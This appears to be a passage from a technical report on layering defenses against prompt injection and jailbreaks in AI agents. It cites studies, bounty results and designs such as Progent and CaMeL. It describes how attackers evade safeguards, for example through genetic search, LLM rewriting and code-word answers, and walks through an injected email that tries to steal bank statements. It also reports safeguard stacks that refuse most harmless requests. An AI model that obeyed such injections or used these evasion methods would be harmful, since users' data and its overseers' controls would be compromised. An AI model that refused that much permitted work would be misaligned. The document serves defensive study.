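Researchers have used antivirus products to measure how much combining detectors helps in practice. Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) proposed running several antivirus engines in parallel as a network service. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) tested the signature engines of 32 products on 1,599 malware samples that decoy computers had collected in 2008. They tested each sample daily for up to 30 days.

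No single engine caught every sample. Bishop and colleagues excluded the six worst engines to avoid exaggerating the benefit of combining engines, and examined every possible combination of the other 26. When an alarm from any one engine counted as detection, about 25% of pairs and 52% of triples caught every sample on every day. Some samples got past 14 engines, so only a group of 15 was certain to catch everything. Combining engines also shortened the wait for a new signature, because the customer had to wait only for the fastest vendor to write one.

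*Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study with 922 samples from 2012 and the 35 best of 42 engines, and found smaller gains. Fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of triples caught every sample. Some samples got past 31 engines, so catching every sample regardless of which engines were chosen now required 32.

These studies are good evidence that a second engine often helps and that the choice of engine matters a great deal. In the first study, a well-chosen pair caught every sample, while some groups of 14 engines missed at least one. Neither study measured false alarms, because every sample was malicious. The samples also came from attacks already in circulation, and nobody rewrote them to get past a particular combination of engines.

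### A rule layer and four judges

Yang measured how the errors of guards for AI agents overlap. The test used 1,119 agent actions, such as shell commands, each labelled in advance as allow, warn or block. One guard was a set of 174 regular-expression rules. The other four were language models acting as judges, three of them versions of Anthropic's Claude and one recorded as GPT-5.5. The miss rates below are for the 560 actions that a guard should have blocked.

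Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2%, or 29 actions, did. Putting these figures into the formula gives a ρ of about 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4% by itself. If its errors were independent of those of one of these judges, 1.4% would have gotten past both, and 1.3%, or 7 actions, did.

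To express such results as a number of guards, Yang defines "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent guards, each as good as the average member of the stack, that would produce the measured joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the guards' miss rates, which for two guards is √(p₁p₂). For the two judges, g is simply 0.105, so

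n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

By this measure, two judges counted as about 1.3 independent ones, while the rule layer and the judge together counted as 2.1. All four judges counted as 1.6 to 1.8, depending on how Yang scored actions that a judge referred to a human.

Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem. A judge from a third company, DeepSeek, overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models did with one another. The overlap was also more stable than the miss rates. When Yang repeated the test with other versions of the Claude models, one judge's misses fell from 95 to 21, but pairs of judges were still equivalent to well under two independent guards.

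### What extra rules added to the stack

How much an additional guard helped depended mainly on how the guard worked. Counting referrals to a human as failures, the three Claude judges together failed to stop 32 of the 560 actions. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge stopped 13 of those 32, while adding the rule layer instead stopped 28.

Adding rules to the rule layer did much less. Yang tried a pack of extra rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the enlarged rule layer and any three of the judges together caught exactly the same actions as before, because nearly all of the new catches were cloud actions that all four judges had already caught.

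A guard that performs poorly by itself can still improve security when added to others. A separate list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, but caught two or three that a group of three judges had failed to stop.

This does not show that a rule layer and a judge are generally independent. Yang found no detectable correlation between their misses, but had too little data to rule one out. The actions all came from the project that built the rule layer, and its developers had used some of them to tune the rules. The rule layer missed 53% of cloud actions, which the standard rules were not designed for. Every guard missed most of the risky commands in another team's collection, and the overlap between the rule layer's misses and the judges' was about halfway between the level expected if they were independent and the maximum possible.

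The evaluation also included no adaptive attacker like those Nasr and colleagues used against single defenses. An attacker who evaded all 174 rules would face only the judges, whose errors overlap.

### Seven safeguards and three kinds of diversity

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers, although they studied jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. They protected Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with seven safeguards and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were:

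- a likelihood filter, which blocks improbable strings of text
- a token-anomaly statistic, which looks for unusual tokens
- two probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at an early and a middle stage of processing
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks both requests and answers
- a priming prompt, which encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator, which runs several slightly garbled copies of a request and returns an answer of the majority type.

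People who call a stack of safeguards diverse may mean that different harmful requests get through when the attacker tailors a prompt to each safeguard, that the safeguards miss different prompts, or that the whole stack is hard to beat. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three properties and found that none could substitute for the others.

When the attacker tailored prompts to each safeguard, the successes against different safeguards were strongly correlated. Excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguard, and the results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the measurement error. Most of the correlation therefore seems to arise because the model gives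 in to some requests more easily than others, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest. This makes it hard to tell from the correlations which safeguards share a weakness.

In a test of every safeguard on the same 800 prompts, the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked a single prompt, so the model's own answers decided every result. A developer could easily mistake this correlation for evidence of a shared blind spot.

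### The best safeguard depends on the attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two main kinds of adaptive attack. In the first, a genetic search recombined stock sentences around each harmful request and kept the most promising versions. In the second, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompt. The table gives the attack success rate for each safeguard, as a share of 300 attempts.

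| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The columns can't be compared overall, because the genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per request and the rewriting attack's language model tried only 24. But the safeguards can still be compared within each column. The guard model was by far the best safeguard against the genetic search, while the priming prompt was useless. Against the rewriting attack, the priming prompt did best and the guard model barely helped.

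The guard model let through six times as many attacks from the language model as from the genetic search, even though the language model had a thirtieth of the budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard model recognised the genetic search's stock sentences as a jailbreak attempt, while the language model reworded the request itself until it seemed harmless. A developer who had tested only against the genetic search might have kept the guard model and dropped the priming prompt.

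### Why single tests don't predict the stack

To estimate how well a stack of safeguards will work, a developer might test each one separately and count the requests that get past all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of attacks on the assembled stack. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the estimate was 47% and the measured attack success rate was 57%. The estimate was also 7 to 9 percentage points too low for each of four pairs they tested.

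One reason is that the attacker targets the whole stack at once and can look for a prompt that works against all of it. The safeguards also affect one another. The priming prompt changes the instructions the model receives, and the aggregator replaces the original request with garbled copies, so neither works quite as it did alone. Chance may also add to the gap, because a request counts in the estimate only if six separate searches all succeeded, and a search can fail on a request where another run would have succeeded.

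Against the genetic search, the best of the six safeguards let through 65% of attacks by itself, and adding the other five lowered that by only about 7 points. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The guard model alone let through 3%, far less than the six safeguards combined. The full stack of seven let through 2%, which is too close to the guard model's result to distinguish from chance.

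These results come from small, old models. Llama 2, the second model tested, resisted so many attacks that several comparisons were uninformative, though the estimate for the six-safeguard stack was again too low. Newer models and guards could produce quite different figures, but their developers would have to attack the assembled stack to measure them.

### False alarms add up

If any guard can block a message, an attack has to get past all of them, but so does every ordinary email. For k guards that each wrongly flag a share f of harmless messages, and do so independently, the share that at least one of them flags is

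1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If five guards each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, their combined false positive rate is 4.9%. The firm would lose about 49 of its 990 harmless messages a month, instead of 10 with one guard. Overlap between guards increases misses but reduces false alarms, because guards that flag the same harmless messages block fewer in total. The guards that add most to detection may therefore also block the most additional harmless messages.

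Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often safeguards lead a model to refuse harmless requests, using a set of 100. The unprotected model refused 8% of them. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of the requests, which predicts a 60% refusal rate for the full stack. The stack actually refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single safeguard had caused the system to refuse. This is slightly more than the 81% they would expect if the safeguards' refusals were independent. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, meant to test for excessive refusals, the stack refused all but two.

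Hardly any firm could use the stack without the guard model, because the other six defenses refused 82% of the first set and still let through 57% of the genetic search's attacks.

One remedy is to block a message only if several guards flag it. Suppose three independent guards each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless messages. Requiring at least two flags gives a miss rate of 2.8% and a false positive rate of 0.03%, both better than a single guard. Independence matters as much here as before, because if two guards make the same mistake, the combined decision is wrong even when the third guard is right.

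In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (2012), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues tested voting between engines on the 2008 malware data. When two engines out of three had to agree, the share of triples that caught everything fell from 52% to under 5%. Compared with single engines, voting still typically cut the average miss rate about fivefold, while pairs in which either engine could raise the alarm cut it about tenfold. Adding more engines did not improve majority voting, because the number that had to agree also rose.

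### When another guard does help

The most useful figure for a prospective guard is the share it catches of the attacks that existing guards miss. In Yang's test, one judge missed 59 dangerous actions. A second judge with the same miss rate caught 30 of them (51%), while the rule layer caught 52 (88%). Tested alone, the second judge would have looked slightly better than the rule layer, because it caught 89% of all dangerous actions and the rule layer caught 87%.

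A guard is more likely to do well on this measure if it works differently from the others, but it also has to be accurate. A guard that blocked half of all messages at random would fail independently of every other guard. It would halve the number of missed attacks but also block half of the firm's legitimate mail.

If the firm already uses a language model as a judge, adding a few rules for attacks the judge is known to miss is probably better than adding a second judge. The firm should first test the new guard on attacks that got past the existing judge and on a month of ordinary mail. It should then have someone attack the complete system by more than one method, with and without the new guard. If the attack success rate hardly changes, the new guard is not worth its false alarms, even if it scored well alone.

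Even a well-chosen detector may miss an attack whose disguise also fools the other detectors. Running the model in a sandbox or not giving it a send tool adds a different kind of layer, because neither depends on recognising the attack.

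## When is detecting known attacks worth the cost?

A scanner may be worth buying even if a determined attacker can evade it, because most attackers are not determined. Supporters of detection argue that attackers reuse whatever has worked before, so blocking known attacks stops most attempts. Detection also requires no redesign, so the small firm could put a scanner in front of its email agent, keep the send tool and go on answering customers.

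A public chatbot may have no tools that the developer could remove to prevent harm. If a user asks it how to make a nerve agent, the answer itself is harmful, so the developer needs some way to recognise the request or the answer as forbidden.

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses but still recommended filters against unsophisticated attacks. The value of such a filter depends on how common those attacks are.

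### Attacks on the open web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google looked for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent behind each match, and had people check the results. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gives no absolute numbers. Other injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. The few that tried to steal data or delete files mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, but it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

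Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases, added results from two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Of these, 95% followed one of 54 templates. Only 13 injections tried to steal data, and thousands were defensive, such as notices against copying personal information. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and at most 1.1% when the page kept its original structure.

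These results are encouraging for pattern lists, both because attackers copy so much and because the false positive rate was low. In the Common Crawl part of the survey, the phrases matched 20,350 pages, of which 9,676 contained a confirmed injection. That is about 8 real injections and 9 false alarms per million pages, a false positive rate about as low as Axelsson's rule of thumb requires.

But both surveys found injections by searching for known phrases, so they would have missed a request worded like ordinary mail. The true share of copied attacks could be much lower than 95%. Both also covered public web pages, while somebody who wanted this firm's bank statements would write to the firm. The surveys are good evidence that copied attacks are common, but we can't use them to estimate how many tailored ones there are.

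### Using alerts and old attacks

Alerts can also reveal that several attacks have a common source. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who found the same templates on several domains and suspected "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". But neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

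A new kind of attack may not trigger any alert. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a known source of attacks can explain a whole window of recent traffic. This could warn operators early, but it doesn't determine whether any particular message is a successful jailbreak.

Developers can also use a list of past attacks as a regression test, rerunning it after each change to check that old faults have not returned. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that, of the jailbreaks the bug-bounty firm 0DIN already knew, 130 worked against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing. The decline does not measure resistance to new jailbreaks, but a developer can use the list to find those 11 failures without having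 to invent new attacks.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has published the best evidence that a trained detector can also make life harder for attackers who adapt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe classifiers that check both what a user asks and what the model answers. They produced the training data in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but restricts purifying certain chemicals.
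2. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category.
3. Software translated and reworded these examples, or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model wrote further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers added a large pool of harmless text, so that the classifiers would learn not to block it.

These classifiers still learn from known attacks, but they also learn which subjects are forbidden, and those subjects stay the same when an attacker changes the wording.

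Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Compared with the model alone, an improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone stopped 14%.

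The next public test did produce a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but over the next two, four participants got all eight answers, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automated grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the test, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and fix the weakness those users had found.

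Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers could still get past the older design by scattering a request through harmless text or having the model answer in code words. The newer classifiers evaluate each answer together with the request. To save computing power, the final version first screens traffic with a simple probe of the model's internal activity and sends only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The table shows how four designs performed against paid testers. A high-risk finding is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions.

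| Design | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. This is a good result, but one finding is too few for a precise comparison. If the final version were no harder to break than the last generation, chance would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time. Paid testers may also miss jailbreaks that more skilled attackers can find. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design either, but experts outside the bounty programme later found one with substantial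 effort and automated tools.

The reduction in computation and mistaken refusals is easier to establish. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation and 87% fewer refusals of harmless requests than the earlier system, whose rate was reported as 0.38% in 2025. Compared with the last-generation design in the table, refusals fell by only about a third.

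An attacker who gets past the defenses may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but only 32% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's claims have held up so far, at least by its own account. A jailbreak led the US government to order that access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, be suspended. Willison noted in June 2026 that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak against Mythos and described the one that prompted the order as narrow. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that the company had reviewed examples of alleged Fable 5 jailbreaks and found only general, already public information.

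Even an excellent classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report.

It is also doubtful how much of this carries over to the firm's email agent. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, so a written rule can forbid the subject. But sending a bank statement is ordinary business, and whether it is an attack depends on who asked for it.

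### Rapid response, then and now

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024), by some of the same researchers, proposes that developers accept that defenses are imperfect, watch for new jailbreaks, and block each family soon after seeing its first examples. The researchers' best method started with one successful jailbreak from each of six families. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each, and the researchers retrained a guard on the results. This reduced the success rate of further attacks from the same families by 99.6%. For variants the guard had not seen, such as Morse code instead of a letter-shifting cipher, the reduction was 93.6%.

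Regular expressions written by a language model also worked well on attacks resembling the examples, but they lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants. Peng and colleagues designed those variants in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the updated guard. They warned that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the developer has to see an attack before reacting to it.

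*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has since tried something similar to update its guard on live traffic. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training texts, and the system retrains the guard. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the training texts were weak in that language.

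Ming and colleagues measured each version of the guard on six threats, so their results show how far an update generalises. The table gives F1 scores on examples kept out of training.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
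| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Updates for other threats raised the score on a given threat by at most 0.11, even after five of them. A threat's own update always raised it more. For the three jailbreak techniques, the updates also helped against attacks reproduced from academic papers, on which the final guard scored between 0.92 and 0.97. Updates therefore seem to generalise well within a family of attacks but poorly to other families.

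Someone also has to notice the new family of attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that updates itself when an input looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it, the two kinds of misinformation looked like ordinary text, so the guard never updated itself to detect them.

None of these tests had an attacker who responded to the update, so the best comparison comes from malware. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed malware detectors over three years and found that regular retraining on new samples nearly doubled their F1 score on ordinary malware, from 0.27 to 0.50. But an attacker who knew the detector still evaded it 98.2% of the time, down from 99.9% before retraining. Training on the evasive samples cut the attacker's success to almost nothing but did little to help the detectors keep up with ordinary malware. Combining the two methods let about 20% of the evasive samples through.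 Frequent updates may therefore protect well against next month's copied attacks but very little against an attacker who tests each new version.

### What a filter saves

Suppose a filter stops 90% of copied attacks and no tailored ones. Two services each face 100 attacks a year. Without the filter, 10% succeed and each success costs $5,000, so each service expects to lose $50,000 a year. The filter costs $3,000 to run. It also wrongly flags 120 of 12,000 harmless messages (1%), and each false alarm costs $25 in delay and staff time, which adds another $3,000.

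| | Mostly copied attacks | Mostly tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Copied attacks | 95 | 5 |
| Tailored attacks | 5 | 95 |
| Loss prevented by the filter | $42,750 | $2,250 |
| Cost of the filter | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Net result | $36,750 gained | $3,750 lost |

With these figures, the filter saves more than it costs if more than about 13% of attacks are copied. Some attackers may write a new attack after the filter blocks their first one. But even if all of these new attacks got past the filter and 10% of them succeeded, the first service would lose money on the filter only if more than 86% of blocked attackers tried again.

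The assumption that all successful attacks cost the same matters more. Someone who tailors an attack to one company probably wants something valuable. Suppose a successful copied attack costs the first service only $500, while a tailored one costs $50,000. The filter still stops 86% of all attacks, but it now prevents only $4,275 of an expected loss of $29,750, which is less than the filter costs. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the expected loss comes from copied attacks, which may be much smaller than their share of the alerts. A cheap filter can be worthwhile even when that share is small. If the total cost, including false alarms, were $1,000 a year, the filter would save money in all three cases.

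## How can a system limit what an agent does, whatever the input says?

A filter that stops nearly all copied attacks can still leave most of the expected loss if tailored attacks do far more damage. A bounding defense, which limits what the agent can do, applies equally to both kinds because rewording an attack doesn't change those limits.

### Least privilege, default deny and the reference monitor

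Computer scientists worked out how to restrict untrustworthy programs long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security courses still teach. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise the three that matter most for agents. Least privilege means giving a program only "the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done". Fail-safe defaults, now often called default deny, mean the system refuses anything that no rule permits. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object.

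Engineers call the component that does this checking a reference monitor. Every action has to pass through it, the programs it restricts must not be able to change it, and it should be small enough for people to verify that it works.

Tool calls are a convenient place to put a reference monitor in an agent. To send an email, the model has to write text requesting a tool call, and ordinary software then checks whether to make the call. A stranger's message may change what the model requests, but not the code that checks the request. This protection fails if the agent can bypass the monitor, for example by running a command that starts a mail program directly instead of using the send tool.

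*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper considers general-purpose agents unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so it recommends building agents with narrower jobs.

### Removing a capability

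The simplest way to limit an agent is to remove one of its capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The small firm's original agent had all three. It could search old mail containing bank statements, it read messages from strangers, and it could send email.

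Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The firm has already considered removing the send tool. It could instead keep that tool and cut off access to old mail, so that a misled agent has no bank statements to send. Or it could let the agent read mail only from senders it trusts, although the agent then couldn't read mail from new customers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

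- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If a job requires all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files or pays invoices.

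An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' mail and can send messages, but has no private data, might send spam in the firm's name. Meta lists spam and misinformation in the agent's answers among the threats the rule does not address.

The rule applies to a session, but dividing the work between two sessions would still leave the second with all three properties if it reads what the first wrote. For example, the first session might read the strangers' mail and write a summary, and the second might start afresh with the customer records and the send tool. If the second session reads the summary, it may also read instructions that a stranger's message planted there. Meta's example of a safe change within a session goes in only one direction. An agent may start on the open internet and then gain access to internal systems, provided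 it loses the ability to communicate when it does.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Removing the send tool may leave other ways for data to leave the system. Willison notes that any tool that makes a web request can be used to send out stolen data, even if it only loads an image. A sandbox closes many of these routes at once. It is an isolated environment in which the operating system, or a simulated computer, restricts the files and network connections a program can use.

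Suppose the firm's agent writes small programs to analyse spreadsheets that arrive by email. The firm could run them like this:

1. It starts a fresh simulated computer for each spreadsheet and copies in only that file.
2. It leaves out passwords, login sessions and old mail.
3. It blocks all outgoing network connections.
4. It copies out the result and deletes the simulated computer.

A spreadsheet might contain instructions that get the agent to write a program for stealing bank statements. The program would have no access to bank statements and no connection for sending them, but it could still produce a false result.

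Many agents need some network access. Meta describes a research assistant that may visit any website but runs its browser in a sandbox without the user's logins. Meta also describes a travel assistant that has private data, so it may open only web addresses that came from trusted sources. It may not open an address it composed itself, since that address could contain private data.

*Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for companies, warns that a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, does not by itself isolate anything. People can easily assume that an agent runs in a sandbox when it doesn't. OpenAI also recommends passwords and keys that expire quickly and work only for the task at hand. Other software can store them where the model never sees them.

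Sandboxes are too coarse for some jobs. If the agent has to answer customers by email, the network rules must allow a connection to the mail server, and these rules can't distinguish a price list from a bank statement. The firm then needs to check each tool call.

### Rules on tool calls

Each tool call has a name and a set of arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email, so ordinary software can check it against written rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that does this between the agent and its tools:

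1. When the model requests a call, Progent looks up the rules for that tool.
2. It applies the rules that forbid calls first. If one matches, it blocks the call.
3. If a rule that allows calls matches, it lets the call through.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

The small firm might allow its agent to read new mail and to send messages to addresses on its customer list. If a stranger's email persuades the model to send bank statements to an unlisted address, no rule matches the call, so Progent blocks it. By default, the agent then receives an error message and can go on with the user's task.

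An assistant that does many different jobs needs different rules for each. Progent therefore has a language model write the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model may propose changes as the agent works. For instance, a user might ask the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the agent won't know that it has to post a message on Slack until it reads the email.

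These proposals are a risk, because the model that makes them may have read an injection. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. Progent adopts new rules P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. Software for solving logical formulas checks this condition, so a misled model cannot talk its way past it. Any expansion needs approval. In the tests, 6% of the proposed changes were expansions.

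### AgentDojo and Progent's results

Many tests of bounding defenses use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates four environments: an office workspace with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, travel booking, and banking. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send a security code to an outsider. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

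After each run, code checks the simulated environment to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader because an injection might mislead it too. Researchers can add adaptive attacks, but the results below come from ready-made ones.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent kept its utility. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools that looked so much like legitimate ones that the model's rules allowed them.

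The 1.0% figure is weaker evidence for the guarantee than it seems. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, so the check on expansions blocked nothing. The result depended largely on how well the language model judged which calls each task needed. When they kept the initial rules throughout, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. An injection could not have influenced those rules, so some of them must have been too broad. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

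*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar point about rules that people write. Progent enforces these rules without exception, but they protect the user only if they are correct and complete, and people easily make mistakes when writing them. Progent also does not cover attacks that need no forbidden call, such as persuading an agent to recommend the attacker's product.

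Rules about recipients cannot stop every leak. The firm wants to answer new customers, who are on no list, so it has to allow replies to strangers, including the one who wants the bank statements. A rule could inspect the text of each reply, but it would have to recognise a bank statement in any form, including a paraphrase. The firm would do better to track where the information in a reply came from.

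### One malicious email in CaMeL

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which uses two models. A privileged model has tools but receives only the user's request. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, like variables in a program, and never receives their content.

This prevents an injection from choosing the agent's actions, but the injection can still corrupt the data those actions use. If the quarantined model has to find an address in an email, an injection in that email can make it return the attacker's address instead. Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to fix this flaw. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls it the first credible defense he has seen that doesn't just add more AI.

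Suppose an employee writes: "Send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. His address is in my latest email." An attacker's message has just arrived and is now the latest email. It contains instructions to forward the firm's bank statements and to give the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
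2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. It may accept the instruction to forward bank statements, but it has no tool for doing so and can return only an email address. It returns the attacker's.
4. The interpreter stores this address and labels it as derived from an untrusted email.
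5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the send tool, which requires a trusted recipient. The address is not trusted, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the employee to approve it.

The attempt to steal bank statements failed in step 3 because no line in the program fetched or sent them. The attempt to redirect the reminder got further, and only the label stopped it.

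CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the program, and that no call runs unless the policy permits it given the labels on its arguments. Both guarantees assume that the user's request is honest, that the interpreter works correctly, and that somebody has written suitable policies and labels. CaMeL does not guarantee that what the quarantined model returns is true. If the program had also taken the meeting time from the email, and the policy checked only the recipient, Bob could have received a reminder with the wrong time.

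CaMeL's designers report that it completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The drop can be larger with another model. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to compare it with their own extension, which checks the whole program before running it. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. The test included no attacks, so every blocked task was legitimate. Both systems blocked 17 tasks. In another 22, both let the program run, but it didn't do what the user had asked. Nikolaou and colleagues expect better planning models to reduce these failures.

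Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries about this because he finds such rules hard to think through, even after two decades in application security. He also worries that users who get too many approval requests will start agreeing to everything.

### Information-flow labels and FIDES

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, a field that dates from the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that such labels usually record integrity, which is whether data comes from a trusted source, and confidentiality, which is who may see it.

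When a system combines two pieces of data, it also combines their labels. Trusted and untrusted data together count as untrusted. For confidentiality, a label can list the permitted readers, and only people on both lists may read the combination:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If only the owner and the bookkeeper may read a bank statement, then only they may read a message based on both that statement and a public price list.

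*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft that uses these labels, and describes two basic policies. One permits an action with consequences only if the decision to take it, and the data it uses, came from trusted sources. The other permits the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

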